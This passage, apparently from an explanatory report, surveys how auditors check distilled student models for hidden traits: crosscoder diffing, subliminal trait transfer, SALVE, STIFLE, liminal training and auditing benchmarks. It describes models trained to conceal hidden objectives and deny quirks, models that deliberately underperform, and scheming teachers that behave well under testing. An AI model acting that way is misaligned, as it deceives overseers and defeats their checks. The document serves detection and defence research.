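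Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, and an earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six. Two ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders with different values of K succeeded on four each by the paper's count, although it lists five for one of them. Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the activation differences of Minder and colleagues on false facts and dangerous advice, equally well on the secret word, and worse on the cat lover. The researchers used the best published scores for the older method.

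In the dangerous-advice models, Delta-Crosscoder consistently found two features, one that made harmful advice more common and one that controlled refusals. Strengthening the refusal feature made the model refuse harmless questions, and weakening it made the model answer harmful ones. The models were trained on bad advice, and the change to refusals was a side effect that a checker testing only for bad advice could have missed.

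The method found something in every model. The paper calls this a false-positive rate of zero, but it is a measure of misses. In most of the models, only the highest-ranked of the three features affected the behaviour, so a checker should expect to spend time on features that don't. Kassem and colleagues also ran the method on two identical copies of a Llama model. Every R among the non-shared features lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features passed the tests. This shows that the method doesn't report differences between identical models. A harder test would compare two harmless students of the same overseer, which differ in many ways that don't matter. All ten planted-behaviour models were also narrowly trained, so the warning about easy test cases applies here too.

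### From a raw difference to a confirmed feature

One of the ten models, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, shows how a checker can get from a difference in activations to a tested claim about what the student learned. It was trained on invented documents about baking, which included the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes, among others.

1. The researchers recorded the activations of the original and trained models at a middle layer and subtracted one from the other. The result was a long list of numbers for each token, with no obvious meaning.
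2. They trained the Delta-Crosscoder and ranked its non-shared features by R. A single feature, number 5306, accounted for most of the effect of the training.
3. They collected the texts that activated this feature most. Common words in them included "cake", "temperature", "450", "butter" and "freezing", so they labelled it as cake and baking facts.
4. They added the feature's direction to the trained model's activations while it answered general questions that had nothing to do with food. The model began to talk about oven temperatures and cooling. Subtracting the direction stopped this.
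5. They asked the original model whether professional bakers recommend 450°F. It correctly disagreed. With the direction added, it endorsed the claim, and with the direction subtracted it disagreed again.

The last step is the most informative because the original model had never seen the invented documents. Still, the direction might make a model agree with any claim about baking. A checker could test this by adding the direction and asking about a different false temperature, such as 200°F. If the model agreed with that too, the direction would represent a general tendency to agree rather than the particular false fact.

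The label alone wouldn't have exposed the problem. If the overseer had meant to teach baking, a new feature for baking would look legitimate, and only the question about 450°F shows that the student has learned something false. Similarly, a stronger feature for safety certificates would appear in the purchasing student whether it had learned to prefer bids with certificates, as the officer wants, or bids without them. To tell these apart, the checker has to strengthen and weaken the feature and see which bid the student picks.

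### Comparing models with different designs

When the overseer is a network with accessible internals, a checker can also compare them with the student's. The two models often have different designs and may divide text into different tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, align the tokens first and then divide the crosscoder's features into three groups. One group can rebuild only the first model's activations, another only the second's, and the third both. The direction of a first-group feature in the second model is fixed at zero instead of being learned during training.

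Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the method on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, about 50 of which were exclusive to each model. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than two other crosscoder designs but usually produced more false alarms. They argue that this trade-off is good for a safety check, because a checker can test and discard a false alarm but can't investigate a feature the method missed.

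There is no list of true differences between real models, so they devised a score for how exclusive a feature is to one model. They trained a linear map to translate one model's activations into the other's, used it to translate the feature's direction, and steered each model with its own version of that direction. Claude Opus 4.1 rated how similar the effects were from 1 to 5, and the score is 6 minus the rating. A high score means that the translated direction didn't reproduce the feature's effect in the other model.

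A comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with the Chinese model Qwen3 8B found a feature in Qwen for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. Both features had the maximum exclusivity score. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening its feature produced propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. The researchers had looked for political features because of earlier work. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

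None of the comparisons paired a teacher with its student. The second did include a student, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which DeepSeek made by training a Qwen3 8B model on the reasoning of its larger R1 model. This student also had a feature for agreement with the Communist Party. The feature could have come from R1, but it could just as well have been in the Qwen model from the start. The comparison can't settle this because the other model was an unrelated American one. Comparing the student with the Qwen model before this training would help.

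A missing feature doesn't always mean a missing concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may understand agreement with the Communist Party without representing it as one direction that corresponds to Qwen's. Similarly, a student might lack its teacher's feature for safety certificates but still check them in another way, which interchange interventions could reveal.

The results also depend on chance. Across three runs that differed only in their random starting point, the broad Communist Party feature appeared in all three and the American exceptionalism feature in two. A checker should therefore train several crosscoders before concluding that a feature is absent. In preliminary experiments, the method worked poorly for comparing models before and after fine-tuning, so Delta-Crosscoder is the better choice for comparing a student with its earlier version.

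### When too much has changed

Distillation on broad data may change thousands of features. About 4,500 features belonged only to the trained version of Claude 3 Sonnet, and reviewing each one for five minutes would take 375 hours. Most of that time would probably be wasted, because Lindsey and colleagues couldn't readily interpret most of these features. More capable students may be even harder to review, since the largest of Baek and Tegmark's students appeared to have more features of its own than the smaller ones.

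Jiralerspong and Bricken had the same problem, and most of the features in their exclusive groups didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They had a language model write a short explanation of each feature, then used steering to test only the features whose explanations sounded concerning. This makes the work manageable, but a harmful feature with a harmless-sounding or mistaken explanation would never be tested.

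A developer can also reduce the number of changes to review by saving copies of the student during distillation and comparing each with the one before. Jiralerspong and Bricken mention that Anthropic used model diffing to follow how, over its training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise that it was being tested. Another option is to distil a second student from a different, trusted overseer on the same prompts. Changes that appear in both students, such as a new answer format, probably come from distillation itself, so the checker can concentrate on the rest.

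It may take less work to start with the student's answers than with its internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared a method based on interpretable features with one in which a language model describes the differences in plain words. An improved version of the language-model method performed about as well and typically found more abstract differences. A reviewer of a broadly distilled student may find "gives in more easily when the user objects" much more useful than a list of two hundred features. But a language model can describe only differences that appear in the answers it reads, so internal methods are most valuable for changes that rarely or never appear in the student's output.

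## Checking for traits the training data did not show

A student can pick up a trait that appears nowhere in its training data. Suppose the purchasing overseer is a language model that favours firms from the mayor's district, and a developer has it write thousands of lists of numbers that don't mention firms, bids or districts. If a student that started from the same original model as the overseer trains on these lists, it may come to favour the district too. Researchers call this subliminal learning. The cat-loving model examined with activation differences and Delta-Crosscoder acquired its preference this way.

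### The number-sequence experiment

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and the latest version of their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. In their main experiment, they gave a model a preference for owls, had it produce data unrelated to owls, and trained the original version of the model on that data (Xie and Hu, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, 2026). This student model also came to prefer owls.

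Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models:

1. They gave the teacher a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling it that it loved a certain animal.
2. They had it continue lists of three-digit numbers until they had 10,000 valid answers.
3. They threw out every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
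4. They trained the original model on the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They put 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" to this student, 100 times each, and counted how often it named the animal.

When the trait was wolves, Qwen2.5-7B named them 8.9% of the time before training and 50.4% of the time after the best run with Qwen's standard system prompt. The table shows how much the result depended on the system prompt, with the other training settings held fixed.

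| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen's prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| None | 1.6% | 19.9% | 18.0% |
| ChatGPT's | 0.9% | 13.0% | 97.9% |

The student in the bottom row shows an obsession with wolves under one prompt and almost never mentions them under another. A checker should therefore test a student with the exact system prompt its developers used in distillation and with the prompts it will receive in use.

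Whether a trait transfers also depends on the training method. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The addition's rank limits how many independent directions it can have. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service whose training method is not public. It is therefore hard to say how much of the distillation developers do is at risk.

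Small changes to training can also cause a trait to transfer. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that two Llama models hardly changed under the usual training. The same data transmitted the trait when the researchers added sixteen meaningless tokens to the system prompt, or trained only the table that turns tokens into numbers. A developer who sees no transfer with one training method therefore can't assume that another will be safe.

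### Students with a different base model

Cloud and colleagues tested whether the numbers contained a message about owls in some ordinary code, which any capable model might learn. When they used different base models for teacher and student, the trait didn't transfer. In a press summary of their paper, Nature Asia says the effect occurs mainly between matching models, such as a GPT-4.1 teacher and a GPT-4.1 student.

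Giving the student a different base model does not fully prevent it from picking up hidden traits. Hu and colleagues cite later work in which traits passed between models with different bases when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. They also trained five students on pairs of answers that a biased model had selected from existing data. Four of the students had a different base model from the one that selected the data. The pairs looked unrelated to the bias, but all five students became more sycophantic or more malicious, depending on the selection.

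Animal preferences are harmless, and Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that most of the traits they studied were simple. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a summary in Japanese, describes a more worrying case in which a student trained on number sequences from a misaligned teacher produced harmful output, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues couldn't reliably reproduce this result with open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

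The student may also acquire a trait that differs somewhat from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) compared 30 traits and found consistent clusters of related traits that transferred to each other, while transfer of the same trait from teacher to student varied a lot. A checker who suspects favouritism towards one district should also ask about similar kinds of favouritism.

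### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved that one sufficiently small training step on a teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. The simplest version of the proof uses squared error. Let θ₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + d, where d is small. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output on the training inputs changes when each weight changes, and let J′ be its transpose.

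1. The teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately Jd.
2. The student minimises ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)‖², where f gives the outputs. At θ₀, the gradient of this error is approximately −J′Jd.
3. A step with learning rate η therefore changes the student's weights by ηJ′Jd.
4. To see whether this step points towards the teacher, multiply it by d. The result is η d′J′Jd = η‖Jd‖², which is a sum of squares and so never negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change has no effect on these outputs.

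Suppose a network has two weights, a and b. Its output on number lists is 2a + b, and its preference for the mayor's district is b. The teacher and student have the same a, but the teacher's b is 0.1 higher, so its output on number lists is also 0.1 higher. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step changes the student's weights by 0.1 × 0.1 × (2, 1) = (0.02, 0.01). The student's preference for the district rises by 0.01, although it trained only on numbers.

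The result is about weights, and a particular behaviour may not follow them. For example, if the preference were b − a instead, the teacher's would still be 0.1 higher, but the student's step would lower the student's preference by 0.01. If the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step on that trait, the student's step cannot weaken it, because d is then the direction that strengthens the trait fastest. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) analyses a similar single-step case in which the teacher trains on one set of outputs and the student copies another. Training on one set affects the other because both depend on the same earlier layers.

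Real distillation takes thousands of steps, and J changes along the way. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the proof covers only the area near the shared starting point and doesn't show that later steps keep pointing towards the teacher. Moving the teacher further from that starting point gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can eventually reduce how much of the teacher's change the student recovers.

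The guarantee also fails if the student starts from different weights. The teacher's change contributes J₁′J₀d to the student's step, where J₁ holds the student's sensitivities and J₀ the teacher's. The dot product of this term with d can be negative. The step also contains a second term, which may be much larger, for all the other differences between the two models. If the models have different designs, their weights don't correspond, so no direction in the student's weights leads towards the teacher.

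### Subliminal learning as steering

The proof explains why some transfer is possible, but not why it is strong enough to notice. It assumes plain gradient descent and applies when all the weights are trained. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the trait did not transfer in language models with plain gradient descent or when they trained all the weights. It did transfer when they combined LoRA with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Without this adjustment, a few weights with very large gradients overwhelmed the small, consistent signal from the teacher.

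Their explanation is that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed direction added to its activations. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations in roughly the same direction whatever it is writing. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks, in a way specific to that model. Filtering removes the mentions of cats but leaves the numbers. A student with the same internals can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, so it also learns to love cats.

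The researchers tested this mainly on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. They measured one vector in the teacher and one in the student:

v(teacher) = average of (activations with the cat instruction − activations with a neutral one)

v(student) = average of (activations after training − activations before)

During training, the student's shift became closely aligned with v(teacher). The similarity stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. Four interventions then tested whether the vectors caused the transfer.

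| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add v(student) to the original model | The model expresses the trait much more often, without any training |
| Reset the trained student's activations along v(student) to their original values | More than half of the trait-related behaviour disappears |
| Remove v(teacher) while the instructed teacher writes numbers | A student trained on the numbers acquires almost none of the trait |
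| Add v(teacher) to an uninstructed model while it writes numbers | A student trained on the numbers acquires the trait |

The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, a model's students generally learned to prefer the ones that steering could make the model prefer. Steering couldn't induce a preference for four of the animals, and none of those four preferences transferred. Students learned even random steering vectors, although these had no recognisable effect on what they wrote.

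This is strong evidence that the vector carries much of the trait, though not all of it. In Qwen, adding v(student) produced a weaker preference for cats than training did, and removing it left some of the preference in place. The effect was also less clear when the researchers trained Qwen for ten passes through the data instead of two.

A checker who doesn't know the trait can't calculate v(teacher), which requires the instruction that produces the trait, but can still calculate v(student) from the student, its original version and some prompts. Because v(student) is essentially the activation difference that Minder and colleagues translated into words, the checker can use the same tools to look for an unknown trait. The warning about varied training data also applies here.

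### Putting a hidden trait into words

Hu and colleagues search for the trait in the data instead of the student. Their method, SALVE, tries to recover the instruction that the teacher had when it wrote the data. If s\* is that instruction and s is a guess, then the original model's average loss on the teacher's answers is

loss(s) = H + average of KL(p(answer | x, s\*) ‖ p(answer | x, s))

As in the ordinary distillation loss, H is the teacher's entropy and stays fixed, so no instruction gives a lower loss than the true one. Trying every possible instruction is impossible, so SALVE approximates the search:

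1. It trains 128 lists of numbers to act as a system prompt, without changing the model. Nobody can read this "soft prompt", but it makes the teacher's data easier to predict.
2. It gives the soft prompt to the model and asks the model to repeat its system prompt in words.
3. It builds the answer one sentence at a time. At each step it generates 64 candidates, measures how well each helps the model predict 256 training examples, and keeps the best four.

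From number sequences generated by teacher models that favoured cats, dogs, eagles or owls, SALVE recovered 20 prompts, 18 of which named the right animal. The earlier method it builds on got 7 of 20 right, and seven other kinds of search got none. The original model named the animal 88% of the time when given the recovered prompts, compared with 98% when given the true instruction.

A checker can use SALVE without knowing the trait and before training a student. A suspicious prompt is evidence about the data, but it doesn't prove that the student has the trait, because SALVE's prompts also mentioned the animal for data that didn't change the student. When the researchers diluted the biased numbers with neutral ones, the prompts began to mention the animal at about the point where the student's preference for it began to rise.

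The method was much less reliable when the researchers had biased the teacher by steering its activations instead of giving it an instruction. In about a third of those runs, the search found a prompt naming the animal but then selected another that fitted the data better, so a checker should also read the rejected candidates. The recovered prompts can also contain made-up details. One that correctly revealed a sycophantic bias also included the claim that the model was "very judgmental about carbs".

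### Looking for what stays the same across tasks

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, look for an unknown trait in the weights. Their method, STIFLE, requires a teacher that can generate several different datasets. The checker trains a fresh copy of the same base model on each and records the change in its weights, Δ. Useful skills should vary between datasets, since writing code and answering letters draw on different ones, but a trait that affects everything the teacher writes should appear about equally in all of them. The method estimates the trait's direction as

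û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is a matrix describing how the changes vary around that average.

Suppose four datasets change the student by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along a favouritism direction, and by 2, 2, 8 and 8 along a coding direction. The average change is 1 for favouritism and 5 for coding, so it points mostly along the coding direction. The variances are 0.01 and 9, and the two sets of changes are uncorrelated. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for favouritism and about 0.56 for coding, so the estimate now points almost entirely along the favouritism direction.

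The checker finds out what the direction means by strengthening it and reading the model's output. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B with planted animal preferences, strengthening the direction made the animal appear in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks.

The checker can find the direction without knowing the trait. But the formula always returns some direction, and the most consistent change may be a harmless formatting habit. The formula can also miss a trait that appears in only some kinds of data. Egan and colleagues consider this mostly harmless, because a student that acquires a trait so unevenly won't show it reliably. Their reasoning is not reassuring if the student's job is to buy equipment and the purchasing data is the one dataset that transmits favouritism.

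### Preventing the transfer

Yanagisawa and colleagues try to stop the student from learning the trait in the first place. Their method, liminal training, adds a penalty for departing from the original model:

loss = usual loss + λ(t) × KL(original model ‖ student)

The weight λ is 1 for the first of three passes through the data, then falls steadily to zero. The student therefore stays close to its original behaviour early on and can move further from it later. The researchers tried this on five models, using number sequences and worked answers to school mathematics problems. The table gives average changes in percentage points. The animal figures are averaged over training because the preference often rose and then fell.

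| Training | Animal preference, from numbers | Animal preference, from mathematics | Accuracy in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, neutral teacher | +0.03 | −0.17 | +25.2 |
| Ordinary, biased teacher | +3.0 | +3.32 | +23.0 |
| Liminal, biased teacher | +0.2 | +0.85 | +22.2 |

The averages leave out differences between models. Llama gained 7.3 points less in mathematics under liminal training, and Gemma still acquired some of the preference. Applying the penalty only at the end worked less well. Rephrasing the prompts and freezing the student's early layers were less consistent than liminal training.

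Developers can apply this penalty without knowing the trait, but they need to know the trait to measure whether the penalty worked. The penalty also doesn't distinguish unwanted traits from intended ones. In another test, a teacher wrote its solutions in French. Ordinary training made the student answer English questions in French about 75% of the time, while liminal training kept the rate at its original 5.5%. If the overseer had wanted French answers, the penalty would have made the student less faithful.

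Liminal training also contradicts a claim by Egan and colleagues that all existing defences require knowledge of the trait. Some do, such as the method in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and Fan, 2026). It limits how far the student can move along a direction that represents the trait, and the developer has to know the trait to find that direction. This limit reduced the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%.

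Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, compared several defences while distilling mathematical skill from teachers with hidden animal preferences. Two defences substantially reduced the transfer of these preferences and kept the improvement in mathematics. One was inoculation prompting, which adds the instruction behind the trait to the training examples so that the student has less need to learn the trait. The form that Egan and colleagues describe requires the developer to know the trait. The other was to train the student on fewer distinct examples and repeat each one more often, keeping the total amount of training the same. A developer can do this without knowing the trait.

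### What distillation leaves behind

A student can also fail to inherit a capability from its teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studied models whose developers had tried to remove a dangerous capability. Such removal usually suppresses the capability without erasing it, and a few steps of further training bring it back. But a student with random starting weights, trained to imitate the altered model, learned the desired behaviour without acquiring the suppressed capability.

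This fits the derivation, which gives no guarantee for a student with different starting weights. Training from random weights takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a method called UNDO, which distils the altered model into a copy of itself with noise added to its weights. Losing the hidden capability is desirable only when the overseer wants it gone. A student could lose a rarely used safeguard in the same way if no training example requires it.

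It is harder to say whether a student would inherit its teacher's misalignment. Redwood Research considers a capable teacher that may be scheming, which means behaving well to protect a hidden aim. The main argument for optimism is that developers have far more control over distillation data than over the original training. To teach the teacher its skills, they may have had to use tasks that it could pass by cheating. Once it has those skills, they can choose tasks on which it doesn't cheat and filter out examples where it does. The student might then learn the skills without the experience that made the teacher a schemer.

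Redwood Research also suggests that the student might become an imitator that predicts what various possible schemers would do. These schemers wouldn't share one plan, and some might make mistakes that developers could catch. Redwood acknowledges that this is speculative, because the student could also learn to predict the original teacher's plan exactly.

These hopes could fail for several reasons. Some examples may contain sabotage too subtle for the filters. Training itself might tend to turn capable models into schemers, in which case distillation would do so again. Or the student might inherit the teacher's internal structure from innocent examples. Subliminal learning makes this last possibility more plausible, especially when the student is the teacher's own base model.

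### Using a student to expose its teacher

Prasanna and colleagues used this inheritance as a test. They took 14 models that other researchers had trained to have a secret quirk, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests, and to deny having it. They had each model answer ordinary chat questions and distilled the answers into Llama-3.3-70B, the model all 14 came from. Then they asked the teachers and students about themselves under three system prompts.

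| System prompt | Teachers that confessed | Students that confessed |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral identity | 4% | 16% |
| Encouraging honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Asking directly | 22% | 65% |

The figures are average rates. Each student's figure is the highest from any copy saved during training, which favours the students somewhat. In a control, the student of an ordinary teacher never exceeded 1.5% under the most direct prompt for 12 of the 14 quirks, so distillation alone is unlikely to produce false confessions.

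The students don't seem to have inferred the quirks from examples that displayed them, since removing those examples made no significant difference. One teacher became more excitable as a conversation went on. Single answers can't show this, but its students confessed to it more than 80% of the time.

A checker can use this approach without knowing the trait. Given three randomly chosen answers to the direct prompt, a language model that didn't know the trait identified at least its topic 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers. A smaller Llama student with a different base model revealed the trait much less often. A developer looking for evidence that a teacher has a hidden trait should therefore distil it into the teacher's own base model, though a different base may be better if the goal is a student without the trait.

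Students sometimes confessed more often and then less often as distillation continued. Prasanna and colleagues think that these students learned the quirk quickly and the habit of hiding it more slowly. Redwood had suggested looking for a similar period when a student already understands the sabotage in its training data but isn't yet misaligned enough to lie about it. A checker should therefore question copies saved throughout distillation, not just the finished student. It is uncertain whether this would work on a real schemer, because these teachers had only been trained to deny their quirks and didn't need to recognise tests.

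## Checking what a student trained on reward pursues

A student that learns from scores instead of demonstrations can perform perfectly in training while pursuing any of several aims. Suppose a purchasing officer rewards a student for accepting safe bids and rejecting unsafe ones. In training, every safe bid has a genuine certificate, no unsafe bid has a certificate, and the officer always recognises the right decision. The student could have learned to buy safe equipment, accept anything with a certificate, or win the officer's approval.

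Two forged certificates for unsafe equipment would tell these aims apart, as long as the student can recognise both forgeries:

| Bid | Student seeking safe equipment | Student seeking certificates | Student seeking approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine certificate | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Forgery the officer would notice | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Forgery the officer would miss | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |

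A student can also have a mixture of aims. Let Q be 1 if a decision is right about safety, F be 1 if it follows the certificate and R be 1 if it wins approval, and let each be 0 otherwise. The three are always equal in training, so a student that maximises

w₁Q + w₂F + w₃R

makes the same decisions whatever the weights are, provided they are positive. The reward can't favour one set of weights over another, and the weights may even change with the circumstances.

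The test that uses a forgery the officer would miss is the hardest of these to set up. Somebody has to produce a document that fools the officer but not the student, and a student that seeks approval may behave well if it suspects it is being tested. Evidence from the student's internals would therefore be valuable.

### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines an early example of an agent with mixed aims. The agent is a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training the cheese always lay in the top-right part of the maze, so heading for the cheese and heading for the top-right corner earned the same reward. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the network went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others.

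Distances in the maze helped predict which route the network chose. In about 5,000 mazes with a square where the two routes parted, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the corner, was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps, which suggests that the network pursued cheese partly because it was visibly close.

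Halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each a rough map of the maze. The researchers found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was, and ran an interchange intervention on them in 200 mazes. Activations from a maze with the cheese in a different place changed the network's most likely move at the deciding square 40% of the time, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The first figure would be below 100% even if the channels carried only the cheese's position, because one move can be right for two positions. The 11% shows that the channels also carry other information.

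The researchers could also redirect the network by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a high value, which often sent it past the real cheese to the matching part of the maze. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the actual cheese worked best, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

The cheese channels represent the intended goal. The researchers didn't locate the part of the network that drew it to the corner, and someone who found these channels first might have concluded that the network had learned the right goal. The network's behaviour in unfamiliar mazes revealed that it also pursued the corner.

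### Reconstructing the feedback a model has learned

People can't interpret a language model's activations just by looking at them. In another early study, *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) used probes to estimate what feedback a model had learned to predict, and compared the estimates with the feedback it had received.

1. They trained three small language models to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward came from a lexicon in which people had rated words from −4 to +4. It was the sum of the ratings divided by five, with limits at −10 and +10.
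2. They chose the five MLP layers whose weights had changed most and used sparse autoencoders to break the activations down into features.
3. They wrote sets of three sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" served as the implied reward for "great". The distance between "awful" and "okay", with a minus sign, served as the implied penalty for "awful".
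4. They trained a linear probe to predict these values from the activations, put its predictions on the same scale as the reward, and compared them with the lexicon.

| Model | Rank correlation with true ratings | p-value | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
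| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |

The rank correlation is the share of word pairs that the probe puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Even the best result, 0.093, means the probe ordered only about 55% of pairs correctly. The probes usually distinguished good words from bad ones, but predicted very little about the strength of each word's sentiment. For eleven randomly chosen words in GPT-Neo, the average error was about 1.3 points. The largest error was for "precious", which the probe rated −0.81 and the lexicon rated 2.7.

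An error like this could mean that the model had learned the wrong thing about "precious", which is what a checker wants to detect, or only that the probe had measured the model inaccurately. Marks and colleagues found larger errors for words that the model seldom generated. This fits the first explanation, since the model would have received little feedback on those words, but it doesn't rule out the second.

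In two further tasks, where models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, the probes only had to classify the implied feedback as positive or negative, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers' labels determined which examples counted as positive. A model that had never received feedback would probably also represent "great" and "awful" differently. The control in the film-review task was a probe with random weights. A comparison with a probe trained on the model from before reward training would have shown what the reward had added.

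The study also offers little evidence that the models used the information the probes detected. When the researchers disabled features that GPT-4 had identified as relevant to the film-review task, the average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m, but didn't change in GPT-Neo.

### The auditing contest of 2025

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether people could discover an aim that a model was trained to hide. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), later reused the model and describes its training. The first stage trained the model on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that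 all reward models supposedly share, such as favouring chocolate in recipes and penalising advice to see a doctor. The second stage used supervised training and reinforcement learning to teach the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

The model's aim was to get high scores from the reward model, and the 47 biases were ways of doing that. The other five biases let a checker test whether a model has this aim or has only learned 47 habits. A model that does whatever it believes a reward model scores highly would act on those five as well, while a model with only the habits would have no reason to.

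*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing the aim, and three of them found it. Kocher and colleagues, who tried Diff Mining on a model with 52 such biases, add that tens of hours of researchers' work didn't guarantee success. They also describe a contest in which auditors examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tasks. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

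People who know the answer can't repeat a contest like this, so later researchers gave the investigation to AI agents. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier work found that agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may have worked largely as an elaborate way of searching the training data. That would help a developer who has all the data and doesn't know where to look, but it would help much less if the student had learned from reward alone what its overseer favours, because no document would describe that aim.

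### AuditBench

A single model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, with 14 hidden behaviours that included flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. They trained each behaviour into four models, one for each combination of two teaching methods and two concealment methods.

- To teach a behaviour, they used either conversations in which another model demonstrated it or invented documents that described it.
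- To conceal it, they collected confessions and rewrote them so that they revealed nothing. They then either trained the model on the rewritten answers or used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains the model away from the original confessions.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In every run, the agent could hold ordinary conversations with the model, and at the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

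| What the agent had besides conversation | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text without the chat format, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answers, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any one of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
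| Summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Whether internal tools helped depended on how the model was trained. The researchers tested five: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. For models that learned from documents and had the simpler concealment training, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that learned from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. After KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

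Models trained with both demonstrations and KTO were the hardest to audit, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools. On these models, the auditing agent did worse with nine of the twelve tools than with conversation alone, and the best tool improved its success rate by only 2.1 points. This suggests that distilled students may also be hard to check, since they often learn from another model's demonstrations too. The evidence is less direct for students trained on reward, because none of the 56 models acquired its hidden behaviour by trial and error against a reward.

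All 56 models also had a behaviour to find, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an agent would report such a behaviour in a model that had none. Even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses out of ten, and a developer auditing a real student would have to investigate all ten.

### From a clue to a conclusion

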